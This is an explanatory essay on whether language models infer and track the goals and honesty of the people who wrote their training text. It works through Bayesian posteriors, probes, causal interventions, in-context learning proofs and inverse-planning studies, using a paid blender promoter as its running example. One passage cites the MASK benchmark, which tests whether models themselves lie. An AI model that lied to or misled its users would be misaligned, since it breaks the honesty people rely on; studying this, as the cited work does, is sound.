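# Do language models track posterior beliefs about the goals and honesty of text authors?

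## What it means to track an author's goals and honesty

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. People wrote most of that text, and what they wrote depended on what they wanted, what they believed and whether they meant to be honest, which they seldom stated. A model tracks an author's goals and honesty if it estimates them from the text so far and revises the estimate as more text arrives.

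A blender review in an online shop might begin, "Best blender I have ever owned. It has never let me down." The writer may be a satisfied buyer or a promoter paid by the manufacturer. Both could open this way, but the buyer is likely to soon mention a small complaint, such as the noise, and the promoter to offer a discount code. A program that has to predict the rest of the review would do better with some estimate of which of the two was writing.

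Language models predict text one token at a time, a process called next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an automatic procedure compares this prediction with the token that followed and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

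Whether a buyer or a promoter wrote the review is a latent variable, a fact that shapes the text without appearing in it. Probability theory has a standard recipe for estimating such things. Suppose (the figures are invented) that promoters write one in ten of the glowing reviews on the site. That is the prior, the probability before anyone reads the review. The review then continues: "Use code BLEND20 for a fifth off." Suppose one promoter in five writes a line like that, and one buyer in a hundred. Those are the likelihoods, the probability of the text given each kind of author. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods:

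posterior odds = (1 / 9) × (0.20 / 0.01) = 20 / 9

The posterior, the probability that the author is a promoter given the line, is therefore 20 in 29, or about 69 per cent. An ideal predictor would hold a joint posterior over all the relevant latent variables, called its belief state. It would predict the next text by averaging over what each possible author might write, weighted by that posterior.

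### Author, character, user and model

The author is whoever produced the text, as distinct from, for example, the characters in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, and he gives her a lukewarm one because he wants the job himself. To continue the story well, a model needs some understanding of what David wants and what Linda fails to suspect. It also needs some understanding of the story's implicit author, who has a different goal, perhaps to portray a neat betrayal in a few sentences. The author isn't being dishonest by writing about a character who deceives someone.

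When a chatbot user pastes in the blender review and asks whether to trust it, the user wrote the question but not the review, and the two writers may have quite different motives. Marks and colleagues attribute the chatbot's replies to yet another character, the Assistant, whose lines the model predicts.

A language model is distinct from the authors and characters it imitates. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that there is no reason to expect a model trained on people who contradict one another to hold a single opinion overall, though it may reproduce any one person's opinions in context. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, similarly separate a simulator from the characters it simulates. They compare a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only gives answers that fit the earlier ones.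 On this view, the model maintains a distribution over characters, which narrows as the dialogue goes on. Shanahan and colleagues add that this describes behaviour. It leaves open whether anything inside the network represents the distribution.

### Goal, belief, competence and honesty

An author's goal is what they want the text to achieve, such as making a sale, warning other shoppers or getting a laugh. Their beliefs are what they think is true. Their competence is how well their beliefs about the subject tend to match the facts. For example, someone who has run a café kitchen for ten years is more competent on blenders than someone who unboxed one this morning. An author is honest if they say what they believe and don't intend to mislead.

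An author's goals and honesty can vary separately. A paid promoter who thinks a blender is superb and says so is writing an honest review with a commercial goal. Readers most need to distinguish competence from honesty. A novice's errors may fall in either direction, whereas a dishonest promoter's will nearly all favour the blender, so a reader who treats the two alike will correct at least one of them wrongly. Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for monitoring both competence and honesty, which *Under the Influence* (2026) describes as keeping watch on other people's reliability and motivations.

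Honesty also differs from truth. If the buyer writes that the jug is glass because the box says so, but it is actually clear plastic, the buyer is honest even though the sentence is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. This definition doesn't require the statement to be false, so a person can lie by saying something true. In the entry's example, from Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade is in fact in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true.

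The promoter can also mislead more subtly, by saying something true. For example, they could write "It has never let me down" about a blender they have used only twice. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. It is not a lie on the traditional definition (some philosophers disagree), but it is plainly not honest.

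*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from inaccuracy. A person lies when they state something that differs from what they believe, intending the hearer to accept it. They are inaccurate when what they believe differs from the truth. The benchmark tests whether models themselves lie, not whether they can judge the honesty of others, but both comparisons apply to any author. Neither comparison detects the paltering promoter, who believes the statement they make and whose dishonesty lies only in their intent. A program that flagged every false sentence in a set of reviews would therefore catch the mistaken buyer but miss this promoter.

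Shanahan and colleagues list three reasons why a person might say something false: sincere error, deliberate deception, and a simple tendency to make things up. The third falls awkwardly between the other two. A reviewer who pads a paragraph with invented details may not care what anyone ends up believing, so "liar" seems too strong. But the reviewer is still not honest, because they are not saying what they believe.

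### Three claims that a study may support

"The model understands why people write what they write" can mean at least three things:

1. The model answers questions about motives correctly.
2. The model's internal state carries information about motives.
3. The model holds a calibrated posterior over motives and uses it when it predicts text.

Researchers can test the claim about answers by showing a model many reviews, asking which ones a promoter wrote, and counting the correct replies. But a model can produce correct replies in more than one way. Millière and Buckner revisit a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a machine holds a conversation by looking up replies that a large team wrote in advance. Similarly, a model's training text is so large that it may contain the test question and its answer, and a correct reply would then reveal little about how the model handles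 a new review.

Wrong replies are also ambiguous, partly because of how developers build chatbots. They start with a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token, and turn it into an assistant through post-training. In this stage they fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen set of examples) on sample dialogues and adjust it towards the replies that human or AI judges prefer. Post-training can change what a model says about a text without removing what it has picked up from the text. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes this distinction between what a model represents and what it answers. A base model may continue a promoter's review very well and still do badly on a direct question, because nobody has trained it to treat a question as a request.

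Evaluating the claim about internal information requires looking inside the model. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer while drawing in information from earlier tokens. This changing vector is called the residual stream. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that the next-token prediction depends only on the final version of the vector at the last token. Information about the author can therefore affect the prediction only if it reaches that final vector.

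Researchers read such vectors with a probe, a small separate classifier. They might collect vectors from reviews whose authors they know, and train the probe to sort them into buyers and promoters. The simplest kind multiplies the vector by a set of weights, adds a constant and converts the result into probabilities. If the probe succeeds on new reviews, the vectors carry information about the author in the technical sense that Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, spells out:

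I(A; R) = H(A) − H(A | R)

Here A is the kind of author, R is the internal state, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The quantity I is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about A.

That test is easy to pass, because the review itself carries information about its author, so a state that only stored the words would pass. A probe can also detect something other than its intended target. If the promoters in the sample use more exclamation marks, a probe for "promoter" may be a probe for punctuation. More complex probes make this worse. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that they may reach higher accuracy by inferring features that the network does not use. Yetman compares this to a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, although nobody uses that information to navigate.

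The theory of prediction concerns the claim about a posterior, which is the most demanding. Andreas draws a related distinction between inferring an author's beliefs, desires and intentions and having those inferences causally drive the prediction. A crude internal label such as "promoter" or "buyer" could meet both of his conditions, but it would not be a posterior, because a posterior has to distinguish a 69 per cent chance from a 95 per cent one.

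### Four tests for a posterior

**Does the estimate move with the evidence, in the right direction and by the right amount?** In the blender example, the discount code should multiply the odds that the author is a promoter by 20. A model that raised its probability from 10% to 50% would have multiplied the odds by only 9. Its estimate would have moved in the right direction, but a little under three quarters of the right distance on the logarithmic scale that researchers use.

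Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, turn this into a measurement. They take a sentence such as "My favourite author is" and record the probability that a model gives to Jane Austen and to William Shakespeare as the continuation, before and after the speaker mentions preferring social observers. In a separate run they put the name first and record how probable the remark about social observers then becomes. The second measurement gives the expected update:

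expected update = log [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

For a perfect Bayesian, observed and expected updates are equal, so plotting one against the other gives a slope of 1. The researchers' main metric is the correlation between them, which is a less strict test. A model that always updated half as far as it should would have a slope of 0.5 but still a correlation of 1.

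Another check does not require likelihoods. Before a Bayesian sees new evidence, the average of its possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal its current probability. This is called the martingale property. For example, if the discount line appears, the probability that the author is a promoter rises from 10 to 69 per cent, and if it does not, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. These outcomes have chances of roughly 3 and 97 per cent, so the weighted average is still 10 per cent. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats the property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning when the order of the observations does not matter. It is not a sufficient condition, because an estimate that never changed would also satisfy it.

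**The estimate should depend on the prior.** The same discount code in a glowing review should lead to different conclusions on different sites. If promoters write half of a site's glowing reviews, the code raises the probability that the reviewer is a promoter from 50 to 95 per cent. If the shop verifies purchases and promoters write only one glowing review in a thousand, the code raises that probability to about 2 per cent. A model that reacted only to the code would give the same estimate on both sites.

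*BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying how much models defer to users' opinions, applies a version of this test to probabilities that a model states. It elicits a prior and a posterior from the model, then compares the posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from that prior. This detects inconsistency, but a model that starts from an absurd prior and updates it correctly would still pass.

**Is the estimate calibrated?** A model's estimates are calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, promoters should have written about 70 per cent of the reviews to which the model assigns a 70 per cent chance of a promoter. To check this, researchers need to know who wrote each text. They also need the other tests, because a model can be calibrated without being able to tell promoters' reviews from the rest. Promoters wrote 10 per cent of the reviews on the original site,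 so a model that answered "10 per cent" to every review there would be perfectly calibrated.

The standard training objective rewards a language model for accurate token probabilities, but this does not settle whether the model tracks an author's goals and honesty. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that the objective is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. These are probabilities of words, and nothing in the objective refers to the world outside the text, so a high probability means that a sentence is typical, not that it is correct. For example, the probability that a model assigns to the words "this review is fake" after a glowing review reflects how often people write them there, which may be far below the rate at which glowing reviews are fake.

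The source of the tested probabilities matters for the same reason. If a model states its probabilities in reply to questions, as in *BASIL*, a good score supports only the claim about its answers. Token probabilities are a more direct measure of what the model predicts, but Imran and colleagues leave open whether they faithfully reflect the beliefs that guide its behaviour.

**Does changing the estimate change the predictions that depend on it?** Probes cannot show this. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argues that a probe's success is not evidence for or against the model using the information the probe found, and proposes deleting that information to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Other methods alter the information. In steering, researchers push the internal vector in a chosen direction, such as from "buyer" towards "promoter". In patching, they replace part of the internal state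 with the corresponding part from a run on a different text, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) calls an interchange intervention. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the simple example of editing the internal representation of "these" from plural to singular and checking whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples".

For the blender review, an edit towards "promoter" should raise the probability of a discount code, lower that of a complaint about noise and leave the grammar unchanged. If the edited quantity is a probability, a small edit should also have a smaller effect than a large one. Herrmann and Levinstein caution that such tests are easy for grammatical number, where the correct change is known, and much harder for beliefs, whose effects depend on what else the model is computing. An author's honesty is probably one of the harder cases. A skilled deceiver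 tries to write as an honest person would, so the edit should barely change the probabilities of many words in a review.

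## Why predicting text could require inferring the author

Training rewards a language model only for the probabilities it gives to tokens. Any reason to expect the model to track authors must therefore come from the way those probabilities depend on who is writing. If authors fall into types, and a stands for a type, the dependence is exact:

p(next token | text) = Σₐ p(next token | text, a) × p(a | text)

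The first factor is the probability that an author of type a would write the token next, the second is the posterior for that type, and the sum runs over all types. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, write the probability of a whole text in a similar form, with speakers' belief states as the types. Their example is two sentences about having swung swords long ago, which a legendary Viking is more likely to produce than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. After those sentences, a predictor that did not lower its posterior for the coffee reviewer would assign too much probability to text about coffee.

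A model that predicts every text correctly must therefore give the same output as a program that holds a posterior over author types and averages over it. This leaves open how the model computes its output, and whether the types that matter for prediction resemble what people call honesty.

### What it costs to ignore the author

Suppose promoters write 20 per cent of a shop's reviews and buyers write the rest. Promoters open with "Amazing" 40 per cent of the time and buyers 10 per cent (these figures are also invented). The probability that a review is by a promoter and opens with "Amazing" is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the probability that it is by a buyer and opens that way is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. These are equal, so the posterior probability that a promoter wrote a review with that opening is 0.5.

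Later in the review, a promoter offers a discount code with probability 0.3 and a buyer with probability 0.01. The mixture formula gives the chance of a code, first for a reader who has updated and then for one who still uses the prior:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.155

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

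| | A code follows | No code follows |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Loss for the reader who updated | 1.864 | 0.168 |
| Loss for the reader who did not | 2.688 | 0.070 |

The reader who updated predicts much better when a code appears and slightly worse when none does. On average, failing to update increases the loss by 0.155 × 0.824 − 0.845 × 0.098, or about 0.045 nats.

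This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that merging texts with different consequences increases a predictor's expected loss by at least the average of this divergence, however the predictor processes them afterwards. Ignoring the text increases the expected loss by the mutual information between the text and the next token. In the shop, only 16 per cent of reviews open with "Amazing", and the word's absence is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Averaged over all reviews, ignoring the opening word increases the loss by about 0.009 nats.

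Inferring the author lowers the loss, but only slightly. If it helped as much at one token in a hundred as it does for the discount code after "Amazing", ignoring authors would raise the average loss by less than 0.0005 nats per token. Grammar and basic vocabulary matter at nearly every token, so training would probably improve those first.

The pressure to infer the author grows with the length of the text, because the author usually stays the same. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) shows that the summed next-token loss equals the length of a particular compressed code for the sequence. The sooner a model learns from the early data, the shorter the code. In the shop example, a reader who updates correctly loses on average at most 0.50 nats (the entropy of the prior) more over the entire review than someone who knew the author's type from the start, however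 long the review is. A reader who never updates incurs extra loss wherever promoters and buyers would write differently.

Even so, a low average loss is weak evidence that a model quickly infers the hidden source of a text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, generated artificial sentences from 32 grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. They trained one model on the sentences alone and another with labels for all five choices placed before about half of the sentences. When they tested both models without labels, the next-token losses did not differ significantly. But given only the first five tokens of a sentence, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 per cent of the time, while the model trained with labels never did. With 50 tokens, the rates were 83 and 82 per cent.

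### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas fills in what an author type might consist of, using the belief-desire-intention model from the philosophy of action. In this account, a corpus comes about in three steps:

1. A population supplies an author with beliefs B and desires D: (B, D) ~ p(B, D).
2. The author forms an intention to communicate something: I ~ p(I | B, D).
3. The author puts the intention into words: U ~ p(U | I).

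A promoter may believe that a blender is mediocre but write "Amazing" because they want the commission and intend readers to think the blender is excellent. Only the word "Amazing" reaches the corpus. A language model is a smoothed estimate of p(U), the distribution of the words U after summing over everything that could have led to them, including the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions.

Andreas illustrates why the hidden steps matter with a text that begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". A plausible continuation depends on what else a person who believes this would believe. General knowledge is little help, since the belief is presumably false and rare in the training text. When a model generates such a text, its own words become further evidence about the author.

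Andreas also built a toy version, an encyclopedia of 10,000 unsigned articles by three kinds of author. One kind believed a set of statements A, another a different set B, and the third everything in both, including the contradictions. A small recurrent network learned to predict the articles. A linear probe on its internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it generated A-type articles 89 per cent of the time. The network had evidently learned to separate the kinds of author, but the task was easy because they differed only in which facts they listed and had no goals or reasons to deceive.

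The standard objection is that text contains no evidence of intentions. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke, so understanding an expression requires recovering the intent. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation because it sees only the expressions. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to predict their messages. When one islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. But it has never encountered a coconut or a rope, and could not build the catapult.

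Andreas argues that people's intentions leave patterns in the text they help cause, even though training data include no direct record of those intentions. Language models learn a good deal of syntax from sentences without grammatical labels, and Andreas expects them to learn something about intentions in the same way. The claim is only that models sometimes infer partial and approximate representations of what an author believes and wants.

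The two positions overlap. Bender and Koller grant that whatever the octopus learned reflects the islanders' intents, but deny that it could connect the words to coconuts. A model might likewise sort reviews into two groups that match buyers and promoters almost perfectly without knowing what a commission is. Bender and Koller would be right not to call this understanding, but it would be enough for the mixture formula.

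Merrill and colleagues answer the objection with a proof. Suppose that all writers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Someone who has just written "I own two blenders" is then exactly as likely to add "I own a blender" as to repeat the first sentence, because anyone who believes the first also believes the second. If the first sentence did not entail the second, some writers would believe only the first, so the second would be less likely to come next than a repeat of the first. One could therefore use a perfect model's probabilities to work out which sentences entail which. A second version of the proof covers more realistic writers, who balance being informative against being brief.

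The proof shows how writers' goals can make text alone carry information about meaning. It doesn't show that a model could learn who is honest, because it assumes that neither kind of writer tries to mislead, and a corpus full of promoters would violate that assumption. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a program that simply counts sentences would need about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to apply the method to four-word sentences, and about 10 million times as many for ten-word sentences.

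### A proof for hidden document types

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model can infer a hidden property of a document. The proof is meant to help explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 favours "Polish", although nobody trained it specifically to state nationalities.

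In their setting, each document begins with a random draw of a concept, θ. The concept fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. One concept might be the short biography, which tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. The concept stays the same throughout the document, so early tokens are evidence about later ones. Predictions then follow the mixture formula, with an integral in place of the sum:

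p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

The proof compares each rival concept θ with the concept θ* that generated the prompt. For a prompt with n examples, it uses the average log likelihood ratio:

rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

In the integral, the weight of a rival θ relative to θ* includes the factor exp(n rₙ(θ)). If rₙ(θ) settles at a negative value, this factor shrinks exponentially as the number of examples n grows. Eventually the rivals contribute almost nothing to the integral, and the model's most probable answer is the correct one.

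The largest assumption is that the model fits its training distribution exactly. Such a model makes Bayesian predictions by definition, since the correct probabilities are the ones in the integral. What needed proof was that these predictions home in on the right concept even though prompts look unlike the training documents. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof also assumes that θ* is among the concepts in the training data and gives every token some probability, and that the separator between examples does not strongly favour a rival concept. Finally, θ* has to be distinguishable from each rival:

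Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up the evidence that an example's tokens provide against the rival, and the right side bounds how much the unnatural joins between examples can mislead. Longer examples provide more evidence. Even if some rivals remain indistinguishable, the error still falls as examples get longer under some further conditions, because concepts that are hard to tell apart make similar predictions.

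Xie and colleagues then trained networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. The networks answered more accurately when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. Extra examples did not help a network trained on text from a single concept, and networks also failed on prompts from concepts that were absent from training. As in the grammar experiment, a network's loss was a poor guide to how accurately it answered. In one setting, a 16-layer transformer reached a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and answered 85 per cent of prompts correctly. A recurrent network had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but answered 96 per cent correctly.

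Some evidence suggests that ordinary language models behave similarly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of their errors came from poor priors rather than faulty updating. But a coin's bias is simpler to infer than an author's goal, because the bias is a single number and an author may conceal a goal. The concepts in Xie and colleagues' theory are also closer to genres than to motives. The theory would apply to an author's goal only if that goal changed the words enough to distinguish it from other goals.

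### When the text cannot reveal the author

Suppose a promoter learns to write exactly as buyers do, with the same small complaints and no discount code. Every possible review is then as probable from this promoter as from a buyer. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the posterior stays at the prior of 0.2 no matter how much text the model reads or how large the model is.

If one in five honest-looking reviews came from a promoter, a model that gave each of them a 20% chance of being promotional would be calibrated, but it wouldn't identify which ones were. Training would not push the model to do better, because detecting a liar doesn't improve its predictions when the liar's past and future text both match an honest person's.

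Most liars are less skilled, and someone else may write the next part of the page. If a moderator's note sometimes follows a fake review, even slight cues that the note is coming help a model predict the text. But the model then learns to predict whether a lie will be exposed, and exposed lies may look different from unexposed ones.

The same difficulty limits a mathematical result about models' internal states. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, show that under certain conditions next-token training leads to

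f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

Here f(x) is the internal vector from which the model predicts the next token, c stands for the hidden concepts behind the text x, and A and b are constants. If honesty were one of these concepts, the vector would contain a linear trace of its log posterior, which is what a simple probe is designed to detect. The approximation relies on the text nearly determining the concepts. Liu and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by ε, the probability that the most likely combination of concepts is wrong, and their result applies as ε approaches 0. After "Amazing", ε is 0.5 for the author's type alone. Liu and colleagues also mention that a speaker's intent may not show in the text. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) likewise can recover the concepts exactly only if no uncertainty about them remains. The theory is therefore strongest when the text leaves little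 doubt about the author, which is often not the case when motives are hidden.

A predictor could know everything a person would do and still be unable to tell what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They show that any reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, given a suitable planner. A preference for simple explanations does not solve this. For example, someone who writes glowing blender reviews could want to sell blenders and be good at it, or could want to ruin the manufacturer and always choose the worst possible means. The second explanation reverses both the goal and the planner, and is about as simple as the first.

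An observer could thus predict a reviewer perfectly and still be unable to tell from the behaviour alone which of these goals the reviewer has. People infer goals anyway, because they share assumptions about how rational other people are. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and take this as a sign of shared assumptions. Training text contains many such judgements, so a model may learn to assign goals the way people usually do, including their usual mistakes.

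### Other distinctions that predict as well

Computational mechanics, a branch of the theory of prediction, identifies the minimum a predictor has to remember. It groups together all pasts that lead to the same prediction of the future, a rule that *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) calls the causal equivalence principle. Shalizi (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, shows that these groups, called causal states, are the smallest representation that still allows accurate prediction. A predictor can discard any other information about the past, including whether the author was lying if that doesn't affect the prediction.

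These groups may not match the concept of honesty. An enthusiast who loves a blender and earns a commission on it may write much the same review as a promoter who thinks it is junk. Separating the two would do little to improve prediction, though only the enthusiast is honest. A rival firm's employee who writes fake one-star reviews is as dishonest as the promoter, but their reviews have little in common. A model might predict both kinds of fake review well without representing anything they share.

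A model may also predict text without any variable for the author. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives two explanations for why the word "bar" early in a story affects much later predictions. The later words may depend on "bar" directly, or the whole document may have a hidden context. In the blender shop, a two-entry table with no variable for the author would make exactly the same predictions as the mixture formula. It would give a discount code a probability of 0.155 after "Amazing" and 0.051 after any other opening.

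A table covering every combination of clues is impractical when there are many clues, since twenty yes-or-no clues have more than a million combinations. A running estimate of the author's type can be a single number, if the clues are independent once the type is known. This is the best reason to expect a model to learn some summary of the source, but that summary could as easily track topic, style or genre as motive. Andreas describes an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit indicated whether a review was positive with 92 per cent accuracy, and setting it by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas counts this as representing part of an author's intention, but the unit would not distinguish the promoter from the delighted buyer, because both write positive reviews.

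Researchers have tested how much information a text's source adds beyond its topic by placing labels in front of training documents. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw each document's web address performed as well on downstream tasks after 60 billion tokens of training as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels for topic, format or quality made no noticeable difference. This suggests the source carries useful information that a broad topic label lacks. But *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that topic labels written by a language model worked about as well as web addresses. The results may differ because the topic labels in the two studies were not equally specific. In either case, a web address identifies a site rather than an author, and a shop's site can carry reviews by both buyers and promoters.

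Limited capacity also favours simpler substitutes for inferring the author. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that capable models will work backwards from a text to the hidden state of the world that produced it, including the writer's surroundings. But they expect models to represent in less detail whatever affects the text less, and they still consider it possible that a language model might be a loose collection of heuristics. Andreas points out that working out how someone would pursue a goal can take an open-ended search, while a network does a fixed amount of computation per token. A model needs no such search when a review contains the discount code, because the code identifies the writer as a promoter. A careful reviewer who misleads with true statements is much harder to model, and the extra computation would barely improve the predictions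 for most of the review.

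## How people infer goals and motives

People often work out what someone wants from a few actions. Psychologists have built mathematical models of this ability and compared them with volunteers' judgments. Researchers have since adapted some of the experiments to test language models.

### Reasoning backwards from actions

Most of these models use inverse planning, which means asking which goals and beliefs would make a person's actions sensible. The observer needs a forward model, which gives the probability of each action for someone with a given goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use this one:

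P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

In the experiments, an agent moves through a maze, and every step carries a penalty until it reaches its goal, so the best step is the one on the shortest path. The agent chooses steps by a softmax rule, which makes good steps likely without ruling out mistakes. The parameter β sets how reliably it takes the best step, and at β = 0 it moves at random.

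Bayes' rule then turns the forward model around:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a woman is crossing a car park towards one of two neighbouring shops, A and B, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. Each step is towards A with probability 0.9 if her goal is A and 0.3 if it is B. A first step towards A multiplies the odds on A by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.75. A second multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9, raising the probability to 0.9. The observer can now predict her third step with the same mixture formula that applies to authors and tokens. The probability that it is towards A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

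How much a step reveals depends on how rational the observer thinks the person taking it is. If the person has only two possible steps each time, doubling β changes the 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.988 and 0.155, and the same two steps then raise the probability of A to about 0.98. Inverse planning requires the observer to assume in advance how people pursue their goals, which avoids the ambiguity between goals and planners that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

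### Mazes, food trucks and hidden keys

In the first maze experiment, 16 people watched animations of an agent heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall in the middle had a gap. If the agent walked around the wall anyway, viewers rated one of the goals, B, less likely, because an agent going to B could have saved time by using the gap. They treated a route the agent hadn't taken as evidence, as inverse planning predicts.

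Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added false beliefs. In their main example, a student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck and around a building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model reaches the same conclusion by multiplying four terms:

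P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated beliefs, desires) × P(updated beliefs | percepts, initial beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(initial beliefs, desires, situation)

The observer has to infer beliefs and desires together, since either can explain the same walk. A reader faces a similar problem when a reviewer praises a poor blender, because the reviewer may be mistaken or may want to sell it.

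Both teams also tested simple rules based only on the agent's movement. In the mazes, the rule was that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives cross-validated correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| What people judged | Inverse planning | Movement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: current goal | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Maze: goal at an earlier point | 0.95 | 0.91 |
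| Maze: route from a new starting point | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Food trucks: initial beliefs | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Food carts: locations the viewer cannot see | 0.91 | 0.61 |

A high correlation alone is therefore weak evidence for inverse planning. Agents usually walk straight towards what they want, and in those cases inverse planning and the movement rule make similar predictions. Their predictions differ when the last few steps fit two goals equally well. If the agent had earlier ignored the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the movement rule predicted about equal ratings. The rule for food trucks matched people's belief ratings almost as well as the full model did, but most of its predictions fell into two clusters, so it reproduced little of the gradation in people's answers.

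The scores in the inverse planning column also depend on which goals the model allows. In the first two rows, the agent can change its goal, and in the third, it can plan a stop along the way. A version with one fixed goal scored 0.82, 0.57 and −0.03 on those three tasks. Assumptions about beliefs matter as much. When Baker and colleagues changed their food-truck model so that the agent always knows where the trucks are, the model's correlation with people's belief ratings fell from 0.78 to −0.02, and its correlation with their desire ratings fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

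*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to sentences about beliefs, using a model called LaBToM. In the study's puzzles, a player searches boxes for keys that unlock the way to one of four gems. Forty-two people wrote sentences about what the player believed. About 200 others watched an animation of the player and rated, as it went on, how likely some of those sentences were to be true.

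LaBToM uses a language model only to translate each sentence into a formula about probabilities. "The player believes box 3 might hold a key" counts as true if the player thinks there is at least a 20 per cent chance that it does. The threshold for "must" is 95 per cent. A separate inverse planning model infers the player's goal and beliefs from the player's movements, and LaBToM scores the formula against those inferences.

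In one puzzle the player walks away from box 3, and both people and LaBToM favour the sentence "The player believes that box 3 is empty". The player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3. Ratings of that sentence fall more than ratings of the claim that the player *initially* believed box 3 was empty. The player may have been sure that box 3 was empty, or may only have thought box 2 was a better choice.

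LaBToM's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.76, against 0.52 for the best setup with GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. LaBToM's correlation dropped to 0.40 when the researchers replaced the planning player with one who simply moves closer to the gem, and to 0.10 when they assumed the player already knew where the keys were.

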